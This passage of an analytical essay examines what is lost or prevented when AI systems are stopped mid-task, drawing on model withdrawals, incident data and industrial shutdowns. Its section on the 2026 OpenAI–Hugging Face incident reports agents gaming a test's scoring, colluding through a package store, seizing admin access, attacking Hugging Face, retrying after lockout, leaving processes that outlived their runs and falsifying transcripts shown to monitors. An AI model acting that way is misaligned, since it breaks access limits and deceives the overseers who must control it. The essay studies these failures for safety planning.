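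The study could easily have missed a moderate loss. Projects accepted more than nine in ten of these developers' changes even before Fable 5 existed, and in a sample of about 2,000, the person who accepted the change was nearly always its author. A developer who spent twice as long on a change and then accepted it would look just as productive. Users had also had the model for only three days, which is too little time for an organization to dismantle a department because it relies on the model instead.

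A more serious gap for the manager is that Hua excluded the hours after the directive and the following weekend, because changes proposed then might contain code written with the other model. This is sensible for comparing two models, but it removes the period in which an interrupted task would have done its damage. The result therefore describes work with a substitute and provides little evidence about the immediate effects of the stop.

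Of these developers' proposals that named a model, 82.3 per cent named Fable 5 in its first three days, compared with 26.9 per cent in the two weeks after it returned. Some developers may have disliked the new terms, and others may have found Opus 4.8 good enough. Fable 5's developer reversed the stop after 19 days, but the effect on which model people used seems to have lasted longer.

### Other models could do the same harm

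Shutting down an AI system is less disruptive when substitutes exist, but it can also be less useful. Anthropic tested other models on the weaknesses described in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses as Fable 5, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit them. If these results are right, anyone who wanted this kind of help could still get it from other models on the evening of 12 June, and withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to prevent that.

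Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. It had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. But officials have not published their reasons, and they may have worried about abilities that the report did not demonstrate. A bypass that worked for minor weaknesses might have led to one that worked for serious ones.

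Whoever was right, D includes both what people lose and the harm they escape, and a close substitute reduces both. Hua's result is therefore weak evidence about a system that does something no other system can. If such a system were stopped, people could lose a great deal, but they could also escape harm that nothing else would cause. We can't tell from the June withdrawal which would be larger.

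### Complaints and predictions

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a rougher transition than Hua's figures suggest. It reports that developers found automated work frozen halfway through, and that companies hurried to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. Running sessions ended with an error, so some tasks must have stopped before they were finished. But the article names no company, gives no numbers and does not describe what happened to the unfinished work, so it is a reason to look for harm from interrupted work but can't be used to estimate how much there was.

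An article on the legal site Mondaq, written the following month, describes a hypothetical accountancy firm whose AI agent registers every new client, runs the compliance checks and sends out the contracts. According to the article, the firm could tolerate an interruption of a few days, but one lasting weeks or months could be disastrous. The scenario, written by lawyers who advise clients on the risk, is a plausible account of how losses might grow over time.

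The article also quotes Anthropic's standard terms, under which the company accepts no liability for a customer's losses from a suspension. After a fire or a flood, insurance claims and lawsuits leave a record of what people lost. Customers who cannot claim for their losses have less reason to add them up, so the lack of reported damage after 12 June is weaker evidence than it may seem that little damage occurred.

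On the day of the order, Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases by the leading developers. The government did not apply it that widely, so the prediction remains untested. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, because none passed the level that Mythos had set.

### Attachment to GPT-4o

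Lost output is the easiest consequence to measure, but users can also be attached to the model they lose. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users protested, even though GPT-5 scored higher on standard tests. Some preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some said they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of its qualities. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with advance notice.

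OpenAI did not foresee this reaction, but it could have. The attachment already existed in people's conversations and habits, and a survey or a trial withdrawal for a small group of users would probably have revealed it. Forecasts based on test scores could not have revealed it, because a companion's value to someone does not depend on how well it solves maths problems. Hua's measure would also have missed it. The nearest equivalent at the utility may be a night shift that has come to like the agent or dreads going back to the old rota, and the manager would have to ask them to find out.

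OpenAI could correct its mistake because it still had the model. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It gave several reasons, including users' attachment to particular models and the bad behaviour of some models in tests where they faced replacement. Keeping the weights makes it possible to reverse a withdrawal, which is most useful when its effects are uncertain.

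Keeping a withdrawn model's weights does not guarantee that the model will return to service. The company can decline to run it or go bankrupt, and old weights need software and processors that still support them. Whoever stores the weights also has to guard them against theft, particularly if the company withdrew the model because it was dangerous.

The weights are also only part of an agent. They store what the model learned in training, but not which valve the agent has just opened, what it has promised the electricity supplier or when it planned to correct the chlorine order. Most people who lost Fable 5 or GPT-4o could switch to another model and explain again what they wanted. The manager could do that only if she knew what her agent was doing when it stopped.

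## AI agents and autonomous vehicles stopped in the middle of a task

Finding out what an agent was doing when it stopped usually takes an investigation. Companies, regulators and journalists have investigated many cases in which AI systems caused harm, and their reports describe individual systems in more detail than outage data can. Perez's study of such reports is the broadest, and it also shows who or what stopped the systems that did stop.

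### What the incident database records

Perez used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, which held 1,480 incidents. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. For each incident, both models read a summary and up to eight reports, without seeing each other's answers. They first removed 187 incidents in which they judged that the AI system was not central to the harm. For the rest, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether someone could have stopped it.

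He found 241 stops among these 1,213 incidents:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Product withdrawals and court orders usually end a whole deployment rather than interrupt a particular action, so the record probably has few cases like the utility's half-finished transfer of water between two tanks.

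What counts as a stop is also debatable. In 2016 a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child, who suffered a scrape and some bruising, and the robot resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. He does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, although one of its cars had already killed a pedestrian. The difference between the two cases is unclear.

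Nobody stopped the system in the remaining 972 incidents. In 340, someone had the means to stop it but did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority was missing. Legal authority was missing in 92 per cent of these cases for economic harms, 90 per cent for societal harms and 83 per cent for harms from false or damaging information, but only 20 per cent for physical harms.

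These percentages depend partly on a rule Perez set in advance, which required the models to classify harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as cases of missing legal authority. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases in that class. The finding about physical harm depends less on the rule, but it is based on only 64 incidents, and 18 of the 51 with a technical gap involved chatbots that gave dangerous advice or encouraged self-harm.

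In 80 per cent of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed the classification of five. His main result still holds, because settling the disputed cases the other way would raise the share of incidents without a stop from 80 to about 86 per cent.

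Agents, which for Perez include self-driving cars, appear in only 120 of the incidents. Someone or something stopped them in 32 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent for systems that only produce an output for a person to use. Perez can't tell whether the difference arises because people are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. He also warns that the models were less reliable at classifying autonomy than at identifying what had stopped a system.

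For the manager at the water utility, the main limitation is that the coding covers whether and how a system stopped, but not whether stopping it did any harm. All 241 stops may have been harmless, or some may have done more harm than they prevented. A researcher could check the cases for harm, but news reports about a harmful system often end when someone switches it off. Even a careful search would miss some less visible consequences, such as a clerk spending a month correcting records by hand.

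### Five weeks of stops at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left a much more detailed record. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote the METR report with one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit flaws in software. They were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

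People stopped some part of this activity several times, and each time something continued or returned:

| Date | What stopped | What people knew | What continued or returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI took the package store offline and revoked the agents' credentials | Agents had taken control of the store | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again on 8 July |
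| 12 July | Many agents ended at once, including the main coordinators of the attack | METR could not establish the cause | Other agents kept attacking |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked the agents out | An intruder was in its systems, source unknown | The agents themselves, on OpenAI's computers |
| 20 July | OpenAI stopped the active tests | Its agents were probably the intruder | Other work using the same family of models |
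| 23 July | OpenAI reported all work with those models shut down | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | One version of the model, found and stopped on 29 July |

The first recorded decision was to let the agents run. On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store to leave each other messages, and advised that stopping the run was not necessary. On 4 July, the agents crashed the store by using it heavily. Staff did not discover until they investigated the crash that agents had gained administrator powers over the store. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and other episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

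A stop on 27 June would not by itself have prevented the attack, because the attacking agents belonged to later runs, which OpenAI launched from 7 July. It would have done so only if it had also led the company to look harder at what the agents were doing, and to postpone the later runs or change their conditions. The stop on 5 July did lead to an investigation and some repairs, but the attack still followed. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

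On 5 July, OpenAI correctly targeted the package store, which the agents were using to communicate. It replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased their messages, and closed the weaknesses it had found. But it did not change the models or the test, and many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, so agents still had a reason to look for help. Some agents had also been in training while earlier agents were using a message board. OpenAI mentions this but does not claim that it explains what happened next. If training did teach them to look for such a board, deleting the old messages could not undo that.

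### When the coordinators disappeared

Many agents ended suddenly at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, which is the closest the incident came to an experiment on stopping members of a group. They included all eleven agents that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably killed the agents, because so many ended together and none had discussed running out of time.

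Activity on the message board then dropped sharply. That fits the idea that a group of agents depends on a few coordinators, but the agents had also been finding little that helped them with the test, which METR thinks contributed to the drop. The attack continued. According to OpenAI, agents got into Hugging Face's private source code on 13 July and altered part of it, though the change never reached Hugging Face's live service.

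Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out that day. METR found several of their reactions in the transcripts. One agent received an error, guessed that the service was overloaded or down for maintenance, and planned to wait until it recovered. Another considered obtaining a new credential. A third told the others on the message board that this way in no longer worked. The agents had received only a series of failed requests, with no instruction to stop, and they treated the failures like any other technical fault.

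The utility's manager should expect something similar if she revokes her agent's access to the pumps but leaves the agent running. It may keep retrying, look for another route, or pass the problem on to the supplier's software. She can prevent these reactions by also pausing the agent's program. The evidence for them is a handful of examples from a model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, so it shows only that such reactions happen.

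### Seven days to find the source

Hugging Face could not do that, because the program was running on someone else's computers. The company disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a separate alert showed that agents had broken further into OpenAI's systems, and staff at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

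That was on 20 July, seven days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. For most of that time, the agents' developer, OpenAI, did not know it had anything to stop. If Hugging Face had been able to identify the source on 13 July, OpenAI would have had six days to prevent the intrusion into its own systems.

OpenAI also had to find everything it needed to stop. In the first hours of 20 July its staff ended six processes that the models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for messages. Three days later the company believed it had shut down every workload using the family of research models involved. But on 29 July it found another version still running, with little traffic. OpenAI owned the models and the computers and by then had outside experts helping it, so a utility should not assume that its own first list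 of things to stop is complete.

These stops interrupted internal research that no member of the public depended on, so we can learn little from them about what would be lost if OpenAI had to withdraw a product in the same way. METR noticed one drawback: its researchers could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI's precaution was reasonable, but it prevented experiments that might have explained the model's behaviour.

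OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack, but it made this judgment after it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if the people who receive it decide to act, and staff did receive one on 27 June.

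### How the account changed

Anyone judging the incident in July had a poor description of it. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on 21 July, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, and updated the page on 29 July and 26 August. As Perez notes, the early account described a single system straying from its task. The August reports instead described hundreds of agents that divided up the work and handed out assignments. Someone who believed the early account would have expected stopping one agent to be enough.

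The August reports have weaknesses too. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. The researchers sometimes took a long time to notice the agents' mistakes. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the researchers. OpenAI decided which period the investigation would cover and could remove non-public information from the report.

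The attacking agents also worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and METR found such substitutions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The ones it found were small tests and easy to spot, but a more careful substitution would have been harder to find. This is a reason for the utility to compare the agent's log with the water meters, which the agent cannot edit.

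### What remained after a run ended

Ending an agent's run stops that agent from deciding anything further, but its work can continue. In the Hugging Face incident, the agent that started the main message board sent its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. Some agents set up small programs that would send information to the board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. Shutting down either kind of agent at that point would have stopped little of the work it had started.

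Material that agents leave behind can also lie unused until something else finds it. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. According to OpenAI, the leftover material let these agents create new credentials at any time, so they did not need to keep a program of their own running in the store. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have removed this material. Someone had to search the store, delete the material and replace the keys.

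Software that an agent has published is harder to recall, because the operator may not know who has copies. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had reached real organisations' systems during security tests. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, explains that a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and that the package ran on 15 systems.

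If Anthropic had ended that run just before the model published the package, the package would not have reached any of the 15 systems. Ending the run a minute later would have stopped the model from publishing anything else or using whatever the package sent back, but the package would have stayed in the library until someone removed it. Removing it would not have deleted the copies people had already downloaded. Those people would have had to learn that they had a copy and delete it themselves.

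Ending the run prevents all the harm from the package if it happens before publication, but may prevent almost none afterwards. An operator who sees only that the model is behaving oddly does not know whether the package has already been published. This is a reason to add a safeguard at the point of release, such as requiring a person to approve any package, as well as being ready to end the run.

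According to the TechRadar article, no emergency shutdown power would have prevented the incidents at Anthropic, or an earlier one in which researchers blamed OpenAI's agents for uploading more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a similar library for the Ruby language. The article is right that nobody can use a switch against something they have not noticed. It recommends that organisations learn to cut off one agent's credentials without shutting down everything around it. That would make a stop less disruptive, so people would be more likely to use it early. But like any other stop, it would not recall a package that has already gone out.

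### Cars that looked for a safe place

A stopped self-driving car can still block a road or be in the path of others, so its developers have to program in advance what it does when it cannot continue. Perez found 30 incidents in which people lacked the technical means to stop an agent, and half of them involved vehicles.

His record contains only two incidents of systems that resisted a stop. In one, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it in San Francisco in 2022. Cruise said at the time that the car had yielded to the police and then moved on to the nearest safe place to pull over, as intended. If so, the car was following its procedure for stopping safely when it appeared to flee.

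The same general procedure did serious harm the following year. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, hit her and came to a halt. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November and told the federal road safety regulator that its software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was.

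After most minor collisions, it is sensible for a car to move out of traffic, because staying in its lane may cause another crash. The taxi's software did not recognise that a person was underneath, so it wrongly treated moving to its "safe state" as safe. The car would have injured her less by staying still. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay still after more kinds of crash. This reduces the risk of dragging someone but leaves more damaged cars standing in traffic, and we cannot tell from a single accident how often each effect would matter.

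The utility faces a similar choice with its valve. A rule that closes every valve as soon as the agent stops prevents the flood between the two tanks, but on another night it might cut off the only tank still supplying a hospital. A fixed response to a stop needs some information about the current situation, and that information is more likely to be wrong when the situation is unusual.

The first reports mainly covered the impact, and the public did not learn about the dragging for three weeks. On 24 October, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers and accused the company of not disclosing the second movement. Cruise disputed this, but in November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, which left out the dragging. An incident database entry based on early reports like these would describe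 a car that hit someone and stopped, and would omit the harm done when it moved again.

### Many cautious stops at once

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco cut electricity to about 130,000 homes and businesses at its height and put out many traffic lights. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and stayed there, adding to the traffic jams. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

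Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day. But sometimes a car sent a request to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. The cars blocked the road while they waited for answers.

Each of those cars did something defensible, but there were enough of them to cause trouble. Delays can grow quickly once requests for help exceed what the remote staff can answer. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute. If 90 arrive each minute, almost nobody waits. If requests rise by two-thirds, to 150 a minute, the queue grows by 50 every minute. After ten minutes, a car that asks for help has 500 requests ahead of it and waits five minutes, a delay that can jam a junction.

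The consequences of one stop are therefore a poor guide to those of a thousand. A test with a single car at a dark junction would have shown a brief, harmless pause. The thirty utilities that share a supplier's model could run into the same problem if all their agents stopped on the same night and their managers all rang the supplier's help desk. Each utility might have rehearsed its own shutdown successfully at a quiet time, when the supplier answered immediately.

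The failed traffic lights would have slowed traffic even without any Waymo cars, so the stopped cars can't have caused all of the delay that day. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to compare streets where a car stood waiting with similar streets where none did. The length of a car's wait depended partly on how many requests were ahead of it in the queue, rather than on the junction, so some of the delays were close to random. The queue was probably longest when the blackout was at its worst, so the researcher would have to compare cars that sent requests at nearly the same time.

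Robotaxi companies are in a good position to estimate how often stopping a car mid-task causes harm, because their cars record every stop, including the thousands that inconvenience nobody and never reach a newspaper or an incident database. The rate can't be estimated from accident reports alone, since they leave out the stops that went well.

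## Shutdown hazards in reactors, chemical plants and trading systems

Robotaxi companies are still learning what happens when their cars stop. Chemical plants, railways and nuclear reactors have a much longer record, and their engineers treat stopping itself as a hazard. Accidents in these industries show what people need to know about a system to predict that stopping it will be dangerous. The water utility's manager can apply these lessons to the extent that she can know similar things about her agent.

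### Stopping a chemical plant in order

Suppose a vessel holds two chemicals that give off heat as they react. A pump sends cold water through a jacket around the vessel, and a stirrer keeps the mixture even. If someone cuts the plant's power, the pump and the stirrer stop but the reaction continues. The mixture gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction and produces more heat. Eventually the vessel may burst or release toxic gas. Engineers can foresee this because they can measure how much heat the reaction gives off and compare it with how much the vessel loses when the pump is off.

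To stop this vessel safely, an operator would shut off the supply of chemicals, keep the cooling and stirring going until the reaction died down, release the pressure, and cut the power last. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. Designers work out the order in advance and back it up with several layers of protection. If the operator doesn't respond to an alarm, an automatic system of sensors and valves brings the plant to a safe state once a reading crosses a set limit. If that fails too, there are relief valves and physical containment. Many plants also use valves that move to their safe position when they lose power or signal, so a blackout starts the shutdown instead of preventing it.

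IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, makes a similar distinction. A category 0 stop removes the power immediately and lets the machine come to rest on its own. A category 1 stop leaves the power on so the machine can brake, then removes the power once it has stopped. A heavy saw blade might spin for a minute after a category 0 stop, but in a category 1 stop its motor could brake it in a few seconds. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, says the choice should be based on a risk assessment of the particular machine.

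Cutting the power to the utility's server resembles a category 0 stop, while letting the agent close the valve between the two tanks before revoking its access resembles a category 1 stop. A category 1 stop is gentler because it is controlled, but it depends on the machine's own motor working. Likewise, the manager would be relying on the agent she suspects. She could have a separate program close the valve instead, but only if someone has worked out which valves the agent might leave open.

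Regulators learned much of what to require of chemical plants from disasters, even though the chemistry was well understood. British rules on major hazards followed the accident at Flixborough in 1974, and a European directive followed the toxic release at Seveso in 1976. The European Union revised its rules after further disasters at Bhopal and Toulouse.

People can also misread a plant's instruments. In November 2014, alarms at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texs, showed high pressure inside a building. Staff attributed it to water collecting in the vent pipes, a familiar problem. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. The alarms worked and the hazard was known, but nobody started the right response because water had usually been the cause.

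### How Chernobyl's emergency shutdown added reactivity

At 01:23:40 on 26 April 1986, an operator at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button of reactor 4. Within seconds the reactor was out of control. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, explains how the shutdown probably contributed and corrects the group's 1986 account.

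A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Reactivity measures whether the reaction is growing or dying away. Operators control it with rods that absorb neutrons, so pushing the rods into the core normally slows the reaction. In the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, graphite blocks slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split atoms, and water carried away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, which created two weaknesses.

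One concerned boiling. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than the same volume of water, so more boiling left more neutrons to split atoms. That could raise the power, which would boil more water. Other effects outweighed this one at normal settings, but not in the state the reactor had reached that night.

The other weakness was in the rods. Most of them had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part, to keep water out of the space that the absorber left when operators raised it. The core was 7 metres high. When a rod was all the way up, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. An emergency shutdown then had the following effects:

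1. The rod moved down, and its graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel.
2. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity rose in the lower part of the core.
3. The absorber entered at the upper edge of the core, where it had little effect at first. The core was so large that its upper and lower halves were behaving almost like separate reactors, so a reduction at the top did little to restrain the bottom.
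4. The extra power at the bottom boiled more water, which raised the reactivity again.

The rods moved at about 0.4 metres a second and took 18 seconds to go all the way in. At that speed the graphite needed about three seconds to travel the last 1.25 metres.

The size and even the direction of the effect depended on how many rods were already partly inserted. Operators had a figure for this, the operating reactivity margin, which they counted in equivalent rods. Research after the accident found that an emergency shutdown would have had these effects:

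| Margin, in equivalent rods | Effect on reactivity in the first seconds |
|---|---|
| About 30 | A strong reduction |
| About 15, the permitted minimum | A weak reduction over the first six seconds |
| 7 | An increase for the first eight seconds |

Before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, staff were preparing to test whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The grid controller in Kiev asked them to postpone the test, so the reactor ran at half power for hours. Xenon, a by-product of the reaction that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core, and the operators raised more control rods to compensate. Shortly after midnight, the power dropped almost to zero. The operators restored it to 200 megawatts of heat, well short of the planned 700, and went ahead with almost all the rods raised. A later calculation put the reactivity margin at the equivalent of 8 control rods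 just before they pressed the emergency shutdown button.

The test began at 01:23:04. Four of the eight cooling pumps were running off the slowing turbine, so the water flow fell and more of the water turned to steam. Three seconds after the operator pressed the button, the instruments showed power rising dangerously fast, to more than 530 megawatts. Six seconds after that, they showed pressure building up in the space around the core. In the log entry for 01:24, the engineer recorded severe shocks and wrote that the rods had stopped before they reached the bottom.

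The timing fits the explanation but does not prove it. The IAEA group thinks the rods were probably a decisive factor, but says nobody may ever know for certain. Falling water flow was already adding reactivity, and a failed pump or a burst fuel channel could have set off much the same accident. So we cannot say whether the reactor would have survived if nobody had pressed the button, and D, the difference between stopping and continuing, is uncertain even for one of the most closely studied shutdowns in history.

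The group also changed its mind about another shutdown, one that would have happened automatically when the test began if the operators had not disabled it. In 1986 the group said that this shutdown would have saved the reactor. By 1992 it thought that the shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor about half a minute sooner. The experts who met in 1986 had plant records and a Soviet computer model of the accident, but nobody had told them about the defect in the rods, so even in hindsight they were probably wrong about whether the shutdown would have helped.

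### What engineers knew before the accident

Soviet engineers had found the defect by experiment in late 1983, about two and a half years earlier, while starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania and again while starting up Chernobyl's reactor 4. The project's scientific manager warned that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might add reactivity, and expected a more thorough analysis to reveal other dangerous situations. The engineers proposed redesigning the rods to remove the water beneath the graphite and, until that was done, limiting how many rods operators could fully raise.

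Nobody carried out these proposals. The chief design engineer informed the other plants and said he would change the design, but he didn't. According to the IAEA group, many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the defect mattered would never occur.

One of his suggestions, that operators fully raise no more than 150 rods and keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core, might not have worked anyway. A later Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA reprinted, found that this rule would still have allowed a margin of only three to five rods and an increase in reactivity at the bottom of the core. He knew about the defect but had not worked out how it would affect the reactor in its different possible states.

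The operators thought they needed the margin to keep the power even across the core, and did not realise that it also determined whether they could shut the reactor down safely. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. After the accident, engineers adjusted the remaining reactors so that the rods could not rise as far, doubled the minimum margin to 30, and built a faster shutdown system that inserts its rods in 2.5 seconds.

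The utility's margin is the water stored in its tanks. If they hold twenty hours' supply, the manager can stop the agent and spend the evening sorting out the pumps, but if they hold two, the same stop could leave customers without water. She could learn little about stopping the agent tonight from a successful stop in March, when the tanks were full. A display next to the stop button showing how many hours of water were left would help her more.

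### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Engineers cannot use physical laws to predict how a trading program will behave, but people can read its code. On 1 August 2012, a program at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out the causes. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

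The program took customers' orders and, where necessary, split them into smaller ones for the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it when it had bought or sold enough shares to fill a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would send orders without stopping if anything activated it.

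In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. It was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg.

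Senior staff saw huge positions building up as soon as the market opened, but could not tell where they came from. The technical team tried to repair the program while it kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse. Those servers went back to the older version, in which the flag meant Power Peg, and because flagged orders were still arriving, the fault spread from one server to all eight.

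The program made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving 397 million shares, while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million per minute of trading. That total covers the whole episode and does not separate out the losses added by removing the new code.

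Knight's old code had worked only because nobody was sending it flagged orders, and by the time the team restored it, those orders were coming in. Removing the new code was still a sensible thing to try, because rolling back a faulty update usually restores a version that works.

Disconnecting the program from the exchanges would have been cruder, but the result would have been more predictable. No more orders would have reached the market, whatever the cause of the fault. The program accounted for at least one per cent of all trading in US-listed shares, so many customers' orders would have gone unfilled, and Knight would still have owned everything it had bought by then. The staff could have foreseen these consequences without first finding the fault. The SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt the program when it behaved abnormally.

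Knight also had evidence of the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the trading program and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Comparing the files on the eight servers would have shown that one was different. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets.

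### A locomotive at Lac-Mégantic

Railways have long had to consider how stopping one part affects the rest. A London railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rails to warn the next driver. In Quebec in July 2013, shutting down one locomotive allowed a parked train to roll away.

By Perez's account, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil for the night on a slope about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. With no engine running, the air leaked out of the brakes,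 and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the middle of the town, where the fire and explosions killed forty-seven people.

The firefighters shut down the locomotive as intended, but this led to the disaster through a connection they had no reason to think about. A railway engineer could have traced it from the design of the brakes. The Canadian and American authorities responded with orders about how to secure stopped trains. Before stopping her agent, the manager could similarly check each of its tasks for anything that stays in place only because the agent keeps it there.

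### How far the comparison with AI holds

Someone could have discovered the danger before each of these accidents, and at Chernobyl and Knight the evidence already existed. This counts against the idea that the effects of stopping a complicated system are generally unknowable. But the warnings were harder to pick out before anyone knew which ones mattered and, as with robotaxis, accident reports cannot show how often shutdowns go wrong.

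The engineers could also analyse these systems in a way that nobody can yet analyse a large AI model. The behaviour of a graphite rod follows from physics, and Knight's programmers could have read Power Peg line by line. A model's weights are just as visible, but people cannot work out from them what the model will do next. The comparison is closer for the equipment around the model. The utility's valves and tanks obey physical laws, and the program that passes the agent's commands to them is, as Perez notes, conventional software. Many of the effects of stopping the agent occur through that equipment.

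Engineers have also had more chances to learn from repetition. The test at Ignalina revealed a danger that Chernobyl shared, because the two reactors had the same kind of rods. Two utilities running agents built on the same model might learn much less from each other, because each agent has its own memory, permissions and dealings with suppliers. A new version of the model might also behave differently from the one they tested.

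In another respect, software is much easier to test than a reactor. The utility could restore a saved copy of its agent a hundred times, connect it to simulated pumps and stop it at a different moment on each run. Chernobyl's engineers needed that kind of result because the effect of their shutdown depended so heavily on the reactor's state, but nobody could have built a hundred copies of reactor 4 and shut each one down in a different state. The agent's simulated runs would have the same limits as other laboratory tests of agents.

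A safe state is harder to define for an agent, but it can differ between situations. On modern British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations the train keeps moving, and the driver decides whether to stop there or go on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. Engineers could write that rule because they had only a few situations to consider. A utility could probably do the same for an agent that only runs pumps. If the agent also negotiates contracts and writes software, the utility has many more situations to consider, and some will involve organisations it cannot control.

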